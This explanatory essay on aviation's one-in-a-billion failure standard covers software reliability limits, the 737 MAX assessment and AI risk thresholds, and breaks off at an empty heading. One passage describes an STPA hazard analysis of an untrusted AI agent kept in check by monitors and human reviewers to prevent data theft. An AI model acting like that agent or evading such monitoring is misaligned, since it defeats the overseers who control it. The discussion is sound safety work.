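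The FAA's description of the values as "guidelines for acceptable risk" also counts against the strongest version of the objection. If the aim were to make failure impossible, engineers would have no way to choose between checking a standby channel every 100 hours and every ten. They can choose because the rules and guidance tolerate a small remaining risk. The objection is right that manufacturers cannot treat 10^-9 as permission to have a certain number of crashes, but that does not make the figure unrelated to how much risk regulators accept.

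### Downer's argument about stable designs

In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) offers a different explanation of why people can trust airliners. He argues that tests and models have inherent limits, so even a rigorous assessment can contain errors that nobody could have detected. If so, no calculation made before an aircraft enters service can establish the extreme reliability that regulators require. Airliners still appear to achieve it, and Downer argues that they do so because the industry changes its designs slowly, flies them for an enormous number of hours, and learns from the failures. Confidence in a new airliner therefore comes largely from its similarity to older ones.

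Downer's earlier article, *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), contrasted airliners with nuclear reactors. Reactors are too few, and their designs too varied, for operating experience ever to test the reliability that engineers calculate for them. Downer therefore doubts that other industries can get the same results by copying aviation's methods.

The FAA accepts part of this argument in its provisions on similarity. Even for a complex system, a manufacturer may be able to show without a calculation that a catastrophic condition is extremely improbable, if the system closely matches an earlier one. The two must be alike in design, installation and use, and the manufacturer has to demonstrate that the earlier system complies, which typically requires access to all of its design data. A company could not simply cite the good record of a competitor's similar system.

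Manufacturers also use past experience when no rule requires it. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes how they study earlier models' accidents, incidents and maintenance problems when designing a new one. The FAA treats similarity as an alternative to calculation in suitable cases, whereas Downer regards experience with similar aircraft as the main reason the calculations turn out to be right. The FAA's circular, which came out seven months after his book, does not discuss his argument.

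The safety record cannot settle this disagreement, because airliners have had stable designs, redundancy and probability calculations together. Downer's account is most persuasive on undetected errors and shared causes, where the calculation is weakest. It gives less reason to dismiss the calculation altogether, since engineers can still use it to find dangerous combinations of failures or overly long inspection intervals before anyone is hurt.

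If Downer is right, AI developers have a bigger problem than missing component data. They replace their leading models within months and often do not know how a new model will behave differently. Years of safe use of one model would therefore be much weaker evidence about its successor than years of safe flying are about the next version of an airliner.

But stable designs do not protect against careless production. In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening broke away from an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer called it an anomaly for a simple and preventable manufacturing or maintenance error to endanger a flight. A safety assessment offers little protection against such errors either, because the manufacturer's evidence to the FAA that a failure condition is extremely improbable applies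 only to aircraft built to the approved design and operated and maintained by the approved procedures.

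## Flight software and machine learning: parts with no calculated failure probability

The fault tree for the elevators required a failure rate for each control channel. On a modern airliner, much of each channel is software, which doesn't have the kind of failure rate a valve has. Valves wear, corrode and break, so engineers can count the failures in a known number of hours and expect another valve of the same make to fail at about the same rate. Software doesn't wear out. It fails because someone made a mistake in specifying or writing it, and that mistake was there from the first day. Every copy contains the same mistake, so running the program on a second computer protects only against hardware failure.

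Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a program is either right or wrong for a given input, but that its surroundings supply the inputs more or less at random. Errors therefore appear at irregular intervals, and a program in use has a failure rate that depends on how often it receives an input it handles wrongly. That rate is hard to measure before the aircraft carries passengers.

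Mechanical engineers can, within limits, choose how reliable a part will be by setting its design and manufacturing parameters. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that software designers have little such control, partly because their programs often do jobs that no earlier system did, and partly because a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different output. For example, a program that works at 9,000 and 10,000 feet may still fail at 9,500, whereas a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini also argue that building the same functions in hardware would usually not help, because the design errors come from the complexity of the job.

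### Development assurance

Engineers have no failure rate for design errors, so the FAA relies on development assurance, a disciplined process that developers follow to find and correct errors. The agency does not class errors as failures, although it recognises that they can cause failures. Engineers can test every case in a simple system, but the agency accepts that this may be impossible in a complex one, because nobody can list all the states the system might be in or because there would be too many tests to run.

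The FAA recognises DO-178, a software standard from the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE. Version C, DO-178C, dates from 2011. Developers write down what the software must do, link every function to one of those requirements, and test that the software meets them. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, they also check what happens when equipment breaks, sensors degrade or inputs are invalid.

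The amount of work depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. Software whose failure could be catastrophic gets the strictest development assurance level. More critical projects also need more independence between the people who write the software and the people who check it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical software, describe the methods as quite elementary. Developers mainly use code reviews, testing and static analysis, which means examining the code without running it, and they use very little mathematical proof. The work is slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do it.

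The software guidelines avoid failure probabilities on purpose, as Pai (2025) of NASA's Ames Research Center notes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. Recommended practice also leaves errors in conventional software out of fault trees. So when a manufacturer calculates a probability of 10^-10 for losing both elevator channels, the figure covers broken hardware but not the chance that the program in both channels is wrong. Littlewood and Strigini likewise described the 10^-9 requirement as excluding software faults. They disliked the exemption and thought that anyone who sets numerical limits for the other risks in a system should set them for its software too.

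A function whose loss would be catastrophic has both the lowest permitted probability of failure, 10^-9, and the strictest development level. Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could establish that any development method, including one that meets the strictest level, achieves that probability. In a study of dependable software, the National Academies warned that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

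The best argument for development assurance is its record. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step where engineers check the finished system against its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to earlier steps, where engineers identify hazards and decide what the system should do, and cite the 737 MAX crashes as an example. If they are right, developers have been very good at building systems that meet the requirements but less good at deciding what those requirements should be.

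### Three billion hours without a failure

Testing might seem a way to get the missing number. If a program fails at a steady rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Engineers who want 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 10^-9 need a test so long that a program exactly at the limit would pass it only 5 percent of the time:

e^(−T × 10^-9) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 × 10^9 hours

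That is three billion hours. Testing more units at once shortens the wait, but not by enough:

| Units running the software | Time needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| One unit, running continuously | about 340,000 years |
| 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year | about 1,000 years |
| All the world's airliners, at the 2025 rate of flying | about 31 years |

The program must not change during that time. If it fails once and the engineers leave it unchanged, the required testing rises to about 4.7 billion hours. If they correct the error, they have a new program and, strictly, must restart the testing.

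Butler and Finelli used a requirement ten times stricter, a 10^-9 chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A single unit that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure, and they noted that test budgets for such systems rarely covered more than ten units.

The invented fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies 90 million hours in thirty years. If its software never failed in that time, engineers could be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate was below 3.3 × 10^-8 per hour, which is 33 times the limit. For someone who starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, T hours without a failure give only an even chance of another T hours without one. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that better statistical models would not remove this kind of limitation,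 because the problem is a shortage of information.

The same arithmetic applies to the record of verification. Bloomfield and Rushby do not say how many flying hours their claim covers, but ten years at the 2025 rate would be almost a billion hours. If faulty verification caused no accidents in that time, the rate of such accidents, for all systems on all airliners together, was probably below about 3 × 10^-9 per hour. This would be good evidence for the process as a whole, but weaker evidence about any one new program, which may differ from its predecessors in ways that matter.

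### Debugging and duplicate programs

Developers normally fix the errors they find in testing, so they might hope to predict from past improvement when a program will be good enough. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure on each input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to less than 0.001 after the sixth. They fitted a trend to each program and estimated how much more testing it would need to meet their requirement. Finding the last error that had to be fixed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

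Frequent errors turn up first in testing, leaving the rare ones. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the errors each caused trouble only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Corrections can also introduce new errors, and for a safety-critical program nobody can put an upper limit on the harm a bad correction might do.

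Another idea is to copy the redundancy that works for hardware. Separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and the aircraft acts on the majority answer. Butler and Finelli calculated the benefit for three versions that each fail once in a million executions and run once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance of system failure in an hour is about one in a hundred million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

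Experiments have contradicted the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson, whose study Butler and Finelli describe, collected 27 versions of one program and ran a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, and the researchers rejected the assumption at the 99 percent confidence level. The problem would be harder to detect in programs reliable enough for an aircraft. If each version failed at 10^-5 per hour and two failed together at 10^-7 per hour, a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low. Separately written programs may still make an aircraft safer, but nobody can measure by how much at such low failure rates.

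### Ways to get by with less testing

The figure of three billion hours holds only if the failure rate is steady, the tests resemble real use, and someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. These conditions are hard to meet, and without them tests are usually even weaker evidence of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini noted, for example, that engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another.

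Systems that act rarely are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, 1.14 million years of testing would shrink to 1.3 years. Flight control takes ten or more inputs a second, so its testing could not be shortened this way. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it. He warned that developers who merely follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

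Mathematical proof is more promising because it can show that a program has no critical defect for any input, including those that no test would reach. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such a proof stronger in principle than statistical testing, provided that someone has dealt with the doubts about its assumptions.

Those doubts matter a great deal when the limit is one in a billion per hour. Suppose a proof makes engineers 95 percent sure that a program contains no fatal error. They can then be 95 percent confident that it meets any failure limit, without any testing. But if the remaining 5 percent is the chance that it contains an error causing failures at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, the overall chance of a failure in the next hour is 5 × 10^-7, or 500 times the limit.

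Testing becomes much more useful when combined with such a proof. About 19 million hours without a failure would bring the chance of one in the next hour below 10^-9, however often the suspected error might cause failures, because a frequent error would have caused one by then and a rare error adds little risk. This is far less than three billion hours, though 1,000 aircraft would still take more than six years to fly it. The result also depends on the 95 percent, which has to come from judgement about the proof. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining different kinds of evidence would let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not high enough to solve the problem.

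### A neural network that looks for airport signs

Engineers train a machine learning model on examples instead of writing the rules it will follow. They can trace an ordinary program's output back through the logic to a requirement, but they usually cannot do this with a trained neural network, which removes much of what DO-178C depends on. Pai expects regulators to respond by setting a numerical safety objective for learned components, in addition to a development assurance level. Learned components would then have to meet a probability limit, which conventional software does not have to do.

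His July 2025 paper shows how an engineer might turn such an objective into a requirement for a model. His example, adapted from an earlier study, is a system that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. A camera feeds images to a neural network, and the system warns the pilots if they are approaching a restricted area. The pilots are the main safeguard, so the failure condition is minor, with a limit of 10^-3 per flight hour.

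Pai keeps the earlier study's fault tree budget, which allots a probability of 4 × 10^-4 per flight to missed signs. An average flight passes two signs, so he halves this to 2 × 10^-4, or one miss in 5,000. The network examines twelve images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if at least six of them produce a detection. A miss therefore takes seven or more failures out of twelve. If the network fails on 10 percent of images, and each image is independent of the others, the probability of missing the sign is:

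Σ C(12, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(12−k), for k from 7 to 12 ≈ 5 × 10^-5

This is a quarter of what the objective allows. The network could fail on up to 12.4 percent of images before the system exceeded the objective, and Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent. He calculates that engineers need at least 26,393 independent samples, representative of real conditions, to check that the error rate in tests is close enough to the true rate.

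A network that misses one image in ten can thus meet a limit of one missed sign in 5,000, much as two ordinary elevator channels can meet a limit of one in a billion. Both calculations assume that failures are independent, but twelve pictures of the same sign, taken in quick succession by one camera, are not independent. If glare hid the sign in one image, it would probably hide it in the next. In the worst case, where the network missed either all twelve images or none, the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges the dependence but defends the calculation as a way to set requirements, and says that engineers must verify the finished system with realistic sequences of images. He also leaves out false alarms, and admits that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

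That verification is practical for a minor condition, because about 15,000 approaches to a sign without a miss would give 95 percent confidence that the system met the objective. A learned component with a limit of one miss in a billion would need three billion approaches without a miss, so the example does not show how to certify a neural network for a function whose failure would be catastrophic. It does apply numbers to a minor failure condition, for which the FAA does not require airliner manufacturers to calculate probabilities.

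### What the regulators have settled

The rules for such components were still unfinished when Pai wrote. In March 2024, EASA had published a concept paper on Level 1 machine learning, which assists a person, and Level 2, which works alongside one. Pai says the paper proposes connecting safety objectives to measures of a model's performance but doesn't explain how to derive one from the other. Committees of SAE, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE were still drafting an industry standard, and their members included regulators.

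Military & Aerospace Electronics describes the FAA and EASA as adapting their existing principles to AI. Their work covers data quality, model validation, human oversight and monitoring after deployment. Retraining is a particular difficulty because the retrained model may differ from the one the regulator assessed. The magazine expects manufacturers to begin with narrow applications that engineers can verify thoroughly. It does not name any function or severity class for which either agency has agreed to accept AI. Airlines already use AI to support their operations, but not to fly aircraft.

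### Carrying the practice over to frontier AI

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their paper for a conference on frontier AI that the UK's AI Safety Institute held in Berkeley in November 2024. They divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, analyse the hazards, set safety requirements, and check that those requirements deal with the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, verify that it meets the safety requirements, and set out the whole argument in an assurance case.

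General-purpose AI models create problems at nearly every step. Their developers don't know where customers will use them, which makes the first five steps harder. Nobody understands in detail how a trained model works, which makes specification and verification harder. Developers rely instead on random tests, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that these methods give very low confidence. Testing thousands of copies of a model at once saves only calendar time. The tests still have to resemble what the public will ask of the model, and someone has to recognise a harmful answer.

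They also doubt that developers can reach aviation's standard just by putting more effort into their everyday engineering methods. A failure rate of 10^-9 per hour is outside anyone's personal experience, and they think reaching it takes different methods.

Their main suggestion is to depend less on the model. Developers can add a guard, a separate program that checks the model's behaviour as it runs, and verify the guard to a high standard. This works when checking an answer is simpler than producing it. A guard could easily stop a model from exceeding a fixed speed or pressure. Detecting whether a biology question came from a student or a terrorist would be harder, because it requires much of the understanding that makes the model hard to verify. A second model of a different design could also help, but as with separately written flight software, developers could not assume that the two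 would fail independently.

None of the company or national frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined mentioned such architectures. They compared the usual remedy, adjusting the model itself, to "the fox guarding the henhouse". OpenAI has since adopted safety cases and several layers of protection, so this criticism is partly out of date. They also observed that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a function on a particular aircraft. A regulator who followed that practice when setting a limit for AI would assess a model in a particular use, together with the people and safeguards around it.

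Opponents of a numerical limit can fairly point out that aviation does not measure a 10^-9 failure rate for its own software. A regulator who required AI developers to demonstrate such a rate by testing would demand more than any aircraft manufacturer provides. But the objection that AI developers lack component data is also somewhat weaker, because airliners depend on software that has no such data either.

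Aviation still scrutinizes software even though its reliability cannot be measured. Manufacturers put it through a slow, expensive process that becomes stricter as the possible harm grows, and regulators can refuse a system that has not been through it. AI developers cannot simply adopt DO-178C, because a trained model has no written logic to link to requirements. They would need other evidence that gives comparable confidence. Without it, the nearest equivalent to aviation's practice would be to keep the model out of uses where its errors could be catastrophic.

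## The Boeing 737 MAX: a safety assessment that rested on wrong assumptions

In its safety assessment of the 737 MAX, Boeing judged that pilots could easily cope if a new automatic function activated unintentionally. Two aircraft crashed after the function activated, and 346 people died.

### MCAS and the two crashes

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. Boeing found early in the project that the engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). It dealt with this partly by changing the aerodynamics and partly by adding the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the tailplane to bring the nose down.

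*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the version of MCAS that Boeing first delivered. MCAS moved the tailplane when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the measured angle stayed high, MCAS moved the tailplane again five seconds later.

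The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but a high reading from one of them was enough to activate MCAS. At the FAA's request, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reviewed the certification. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the team's report, found that MCAS had no voting between sensors and no limit on its authority that would have contained the effects of a fault.

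On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it and briefly extended the flaps. When they retracted them again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few inputs, and all 189 people on board died. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, switched off the electric trim, adjusted the tailplane by hand and landed safely.

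On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its left sensor read about 59 degrees higher than its right. After two MCAS inputs, the crew apparently switched off the electric trim, as the FAA had instructed pilots to do after the first crash. The tailplane was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest they later switched the electric trim back on. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft dived.

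### How Boeing classified the failure

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate without cause and move the tailplane as far as it could. Its functional hazard assessment classed this as "major" in normal flight, two classes below "catastrophic".

The classification depended on how pilots would respond, and the NTSB lists four assumptions Boeing made about this. The first was that pilots would readily recognise an unintended input and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way. The second was that doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength. The third was that they would immediately re-trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the column, and the fourth was that they would follow the procedures they had memorised. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

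Boeing then had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator. Engineers moved the simulated tailplane as MCAS would, but they did not simulate a faulty sensor. The pilots felt the column grow heavier, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose dropping. They did not get the stall warning or the airspeed and altitude alerts that a faulty sensor triggered on the accident flights. The tests therefore did not show whether a crew facing all of these at once would identify the problem quickly.

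The assumed pilot response time was about four seconds, one to recognise the fault and three to react. MCAS moved the tailplane at 0.27 degrees per second, so the tailplane would move only a little over one degree before the pilot intervened. On the accident flights, the first MCAS input lasted nine or ten seconds, long enough to move the tailplane about two and a half degrees.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on response times. The three-second reaction time dated from decades earlier, when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. The guidance was also for test pilots who knew which fault was coming. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even to events they expected. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would restore the trim each time.

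Once Boeing had classed unintended activation as major, the system had to meet only the requirements for that class. The current limit for major failures is 10^-5 per flight hour, ten thousand times the limit for catastrophic ones. The ban on single failures did not apply either, so a design that depended on one sensor could pass.

Boeing put another MCAS condition in the more severe hazardous class, which has a limit of 10^-7 per hour. To meet that limit, the assessment multiplied the probability of a system failure by 1/1000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of flight conditions. With that factor, a system that failed at 10^-4 per hour would meet the limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said this was not a standard way to show compliance. In its view, the 1/1000 factor was meant for choosing which handling tests to fly, not for lowering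 a calculated failure probability.

### Changes that the analysis did not follow

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds. In March 2016 it decided to extend the function to low speeds. Pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator, and the hazard classifications did not change. But the system safety assessment still covered an earlier version of the software, which had only high-speed settings. Boeing did not update the assessment because it regarded high speed as the critical case.

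Boeing separately analyzed failures across the whole aircraft, but for the angle-of-attack sensors it considered only the worst combination, with one side lost and the other giving a false reading. Boeing already regarded this combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore did not cover what a single false reading could do with MCAS installed, which was the fault on both accident flights.

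Some people at Boeing had seen signs of the danger. According to CBS News, a congressional investigation found that a company test pilot had judged an MCAS condition "catastrophic", and that six internal reports over several years had noted this. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers, and the FAA did not require it to. Another employee questioned using a single sensor.

### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

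About a month after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated how many more aircraft would crash if Boeing did not change MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure released the analysis on 11 December 2019. FlightGlobal reports an estimate of 15 fatal accidents over the aircraft's service life. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reports at least 15 for a fleet of 4,800 jets.

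This can be converted into a rough hourly rate. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet would fly 432 million hours:

15 ÷ 432 million ≈ 3.5 × 10^-8 per flight hour

That is about 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. At the limit, the expected number of accidents would have been about 0.4. The assumed flying hours did not come from the FAA, but any reasonable change to them would leave the estimate far above 10^-9.

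The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It had already ordered a change to the flight manual, telling pilots how to recognise the fault and which procedure to follow. The estimate implied a crash every two or three years, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The second crash came less than five months after the first, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later. *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (Polek, 2019) reports that at the hearing where the estimate came out, the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, called on the agency's head to investigate why it had not grounded the aircraft sooner.

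One early crash does not prove that an estimated average was wrong. But the FAA's decision shows that a regulator can calculate a risk well above its own certification limit and still accept it for a time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA consider tolerating much less risk, for example 10 to 25 percent of the usual amount, while the manufacturer prepares a fix after a fatal accident. A National Academies panel later made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's method, although the agency declined to discuss the MAX estimate with the panel.

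### Pilots' mistakes and the 2020 act

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. As section 115 of the act instructs, the FAA's 2024 circular emphasises that manufacturers should clearly document certain technical details, failure modes and pilots' response times to those failures. Reviewers should now be able to find and question an assumption like Boeing's four-second response time more easily.

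A documented response time still does not give the probability that the crew will respond correctly. The FAA's 1988 guidance, under which crew errors could not feasibly be quantified, remained in force until August 2024. A joint study by the FAA and industry in 2002 also found no method for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB thought that better ways to test how well a design tolerates pilots' mistakes probably existed by then. It recommended that the FAA develop such methods with industry and include them in its regulations and guidance.

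Leaving crew error out of the calculation can make a large difference. Suppose that MCAS activated wrongly once in 100,000 flight hours, or 10^-5 per hour. To keep the resulting crashes within 10^-9 per hour, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to recover:

10^-5 × 10^-4 = 10^-9 per flight hour

If one crew in 100 failed to recover, the rate would be a hundred times the limit. By classing the condition as major, Boeing in effect treated recovery as certain. Of the three flights the NTSB examined, one landed and two crashed. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but two crashes in three flights are very hard to reconcile with one failure in 10,000.

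### Two lessons from the same assessment

Some people conclude from the MAX that a numerical target gives false comfort. The one-in-a-billion limit applies only to conditions that engineers have classified as catastrophic, and if they wrongly choose a lower class, the calculations for that class won't reveal the mistake. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, makes a similar argument about the whole regulatory system. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee's staff considered two crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months clear evidence that the system itself was "fundamentally flawed".

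Others conclude that the rule was sound and Boeing misapplied it. If Boeing had classed unintended activation as catastrophic, the design would have failed the single-failure test, whatever the sensor's failure rate. There is good evidence that Boeing could have reached that classification. Under its own instructions for safe design, engineers were to consider removing a hazard, or adding protective features and warnings, before relying on pilots. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly partly on condition that the controls and warnings had been designed to minimise crew errors.

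The FAA was also poorly placed to correct the mistake. It initially kept responsibility for approving safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. About 1,500 people worked in that part of Boeing, overseen by an FAA office of 45. Information about MCAS was scattered across many documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

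The second conclusion is right about what would have stopped this design, but that safeguard is the ban on single failures, not the 10^-9 figure. The conclusion also understates the role of official guidance, since the assumptions about pilots came partly from the FAA. Even now that the ban is part of the regulation, it covers only conditions that someone has recognised as catastrophic. The Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed a more direct remedy, asking the FAA to check whether each major hazard that depends on the crew's response could be catastrophic.

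The same check would be useful for AI. A developer might class a model's error as minor because a human reviewer is supposed to catch it. The developer would then need evidence of how often reviewers catch such errors under realistic conditions, including when they are busy or handling several warnings. Without that evidence, a low calculated risk could depend on an untested assumption.

### Looking for unsafe interactions

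Supporters of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) argue more broadly that conventional safety methods, such as failure modes and effects analysis, start from failed parts and so can miss accidents caused by how working parts and people interact. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, so analysts ask which instructions or actions could be unsafe in a given situation, even if no component has failed.

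*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages of hazard analysis. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each process, the commands these controllers give, and the information they get back. For every command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it at all, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to apply it for the wrong duration. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise.

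In an STPA analysis of the MAX, both MCAS and the pilots would be controllers of the tailplane. A nose-down command from MCAS is unsafe when the nose is not too high, and a false sensor reading could cause one. It is also unsafe for the pilots to switch off the electric trim too late, and several simultaneous alerts could delay them. This example is easy to construct after the crashes, so it does not prove that an STPA team would have found the danger beforehand.

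The MAX also supports the criticism of older methods, but only in part. Both accidents involved a false reading from one sensor, and a conventional analysis that traced the reading's effects through MCAS should have found the danger. Conventional methods were weaker at analyzing how the pilots would then interpret the alerts and choose a response. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that tools designed to analyze the aircraft alone may be insufficient for analyzing the aircraft and its crew together, and called for methods that can find dangerous interactions between systems.

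In a study that first appeared in June 2025, Mylius tested whether STPA could be applied to frontier AI. He applied it to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent working inside an AI company. The company did not know whether it could trust the agent, so it used monitoring software and human reviewers to prevent harm. Mylius listed six kinds of loss and concentrated on one, the theft of confidential material. He mapped the relationships between the agent, its safeguards and the staff, and usually found several ways each control action could be unsafe. He then explored what might cause four of these.

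He concluded that STPA could identify causes that less structured methods might miss. He wrote that AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way to identify hazards. He suggested using STPA alongside capability thresholds, model evaluations and emergency procedures to check their coverage. He also thought language models could do part of the analysis, leaving less work for human experts.

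STPA need not take a prohibitive amount of work. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used it to look for weaknesses in a service's reliability. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

The AI study demonstrated STPA on one hypothetical deployment, so it does not establish how often STPA would find hazards that other methods miss. It also started from an existing list of hazards, and a team that began with an incomplete list could still overlook an entire danger. None of the four stages produces a probability, so STPA cannot show that an AI system meets a limit such as 10^-9. It would be useful for finding failure conditions, and the human actions meant to prevent them, before anyone calculates how likely those conditions are.

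## The 2024 GovAI paper on risk thresholds and the texts that repeat its comparison

After a developer identifies how its AI system could fail and estimates how likely each failure is, it still has to decide how much risk to accept. For aircraft systems, the 10^-9 figure is part of the answer. Koessler and colleagues cited it in June 2024 when they argued that AI needs risk thresholds too, and other writers on AI have since repeated their sentence.

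The 2024 GovAI paper gives the one-in-a-billion figure once, as an example from another industry. It does not propose that number, or any other, for AI.

### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

In most industries with risk thresholds, a company estimates the risk of an activity, compares it with the limit, and adds safety measures if the estimate is too high. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for companies to depend mainly on this method. They recommend using the risk limit to set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable and works out how a model could cause harm. It then sets the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed the limit without extra safeguards.

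Suppose, as an invented example, that a company will let its model add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a thousand people. It estimates that a model able to guide a novice through the whole process would add 5 in 10,000, and that safeguards would prevent nine in ten of those attacks. With the safeguards, the increase would be 0.5 in 10,000, within the limit. The company would set its capability threshold at that level of skill and require the safeguards for any model that reached it.

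From then on, the company's staff would only have to test whether a model had the skill. But the threshold would still depend on the original estimates. If the true increase without safeguards were ten times larger than estimated, the safeguards would not be enough, and testing for the skill would not reveal the mistake.

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they limit the harm itself. A company that considers only capabilities may restrict a harmless skill, or unknowingly accept much more danger from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. If it measures both dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can divide its safety work between them more consistently. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. And a regulator that sets a limit can let developers find the best safety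 measures, which is useful because today's measures may soon be out of date.

The main argument against risk thresholds is that the risk is hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, and developers poorly understand why their models fail. Companies know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates, or that companies could ask separate assessors about each step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it.

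Some critics compare AI models to electricity, which has so many uses that nobody could hold the supplier responsible for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues accept this but answer that regulators can specify which harms count. They think limits make most sense for single events that cause large-scale harm, where no company further down the chain could be held accountable. People will also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but companies already make that judgement whenever they release a model, usually without stating it.

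"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" concludes that, until risk estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. For example, a company whose estimate exceeded the limit might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. It could also leave a capability threshold unchanged despite a high risk estimate, if the capability had large benefits or there were good reasons to distrust the estimate.

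Letting a company set the limit aside after seeing the estimate is reasonable given how poor the estimates are, but it weakens one argument for having a limit, because the company can still persuade itself that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to define the limits, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives. That would not solve the problem if companies still decided when to make an exception.

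### Why the same risk can have different limits

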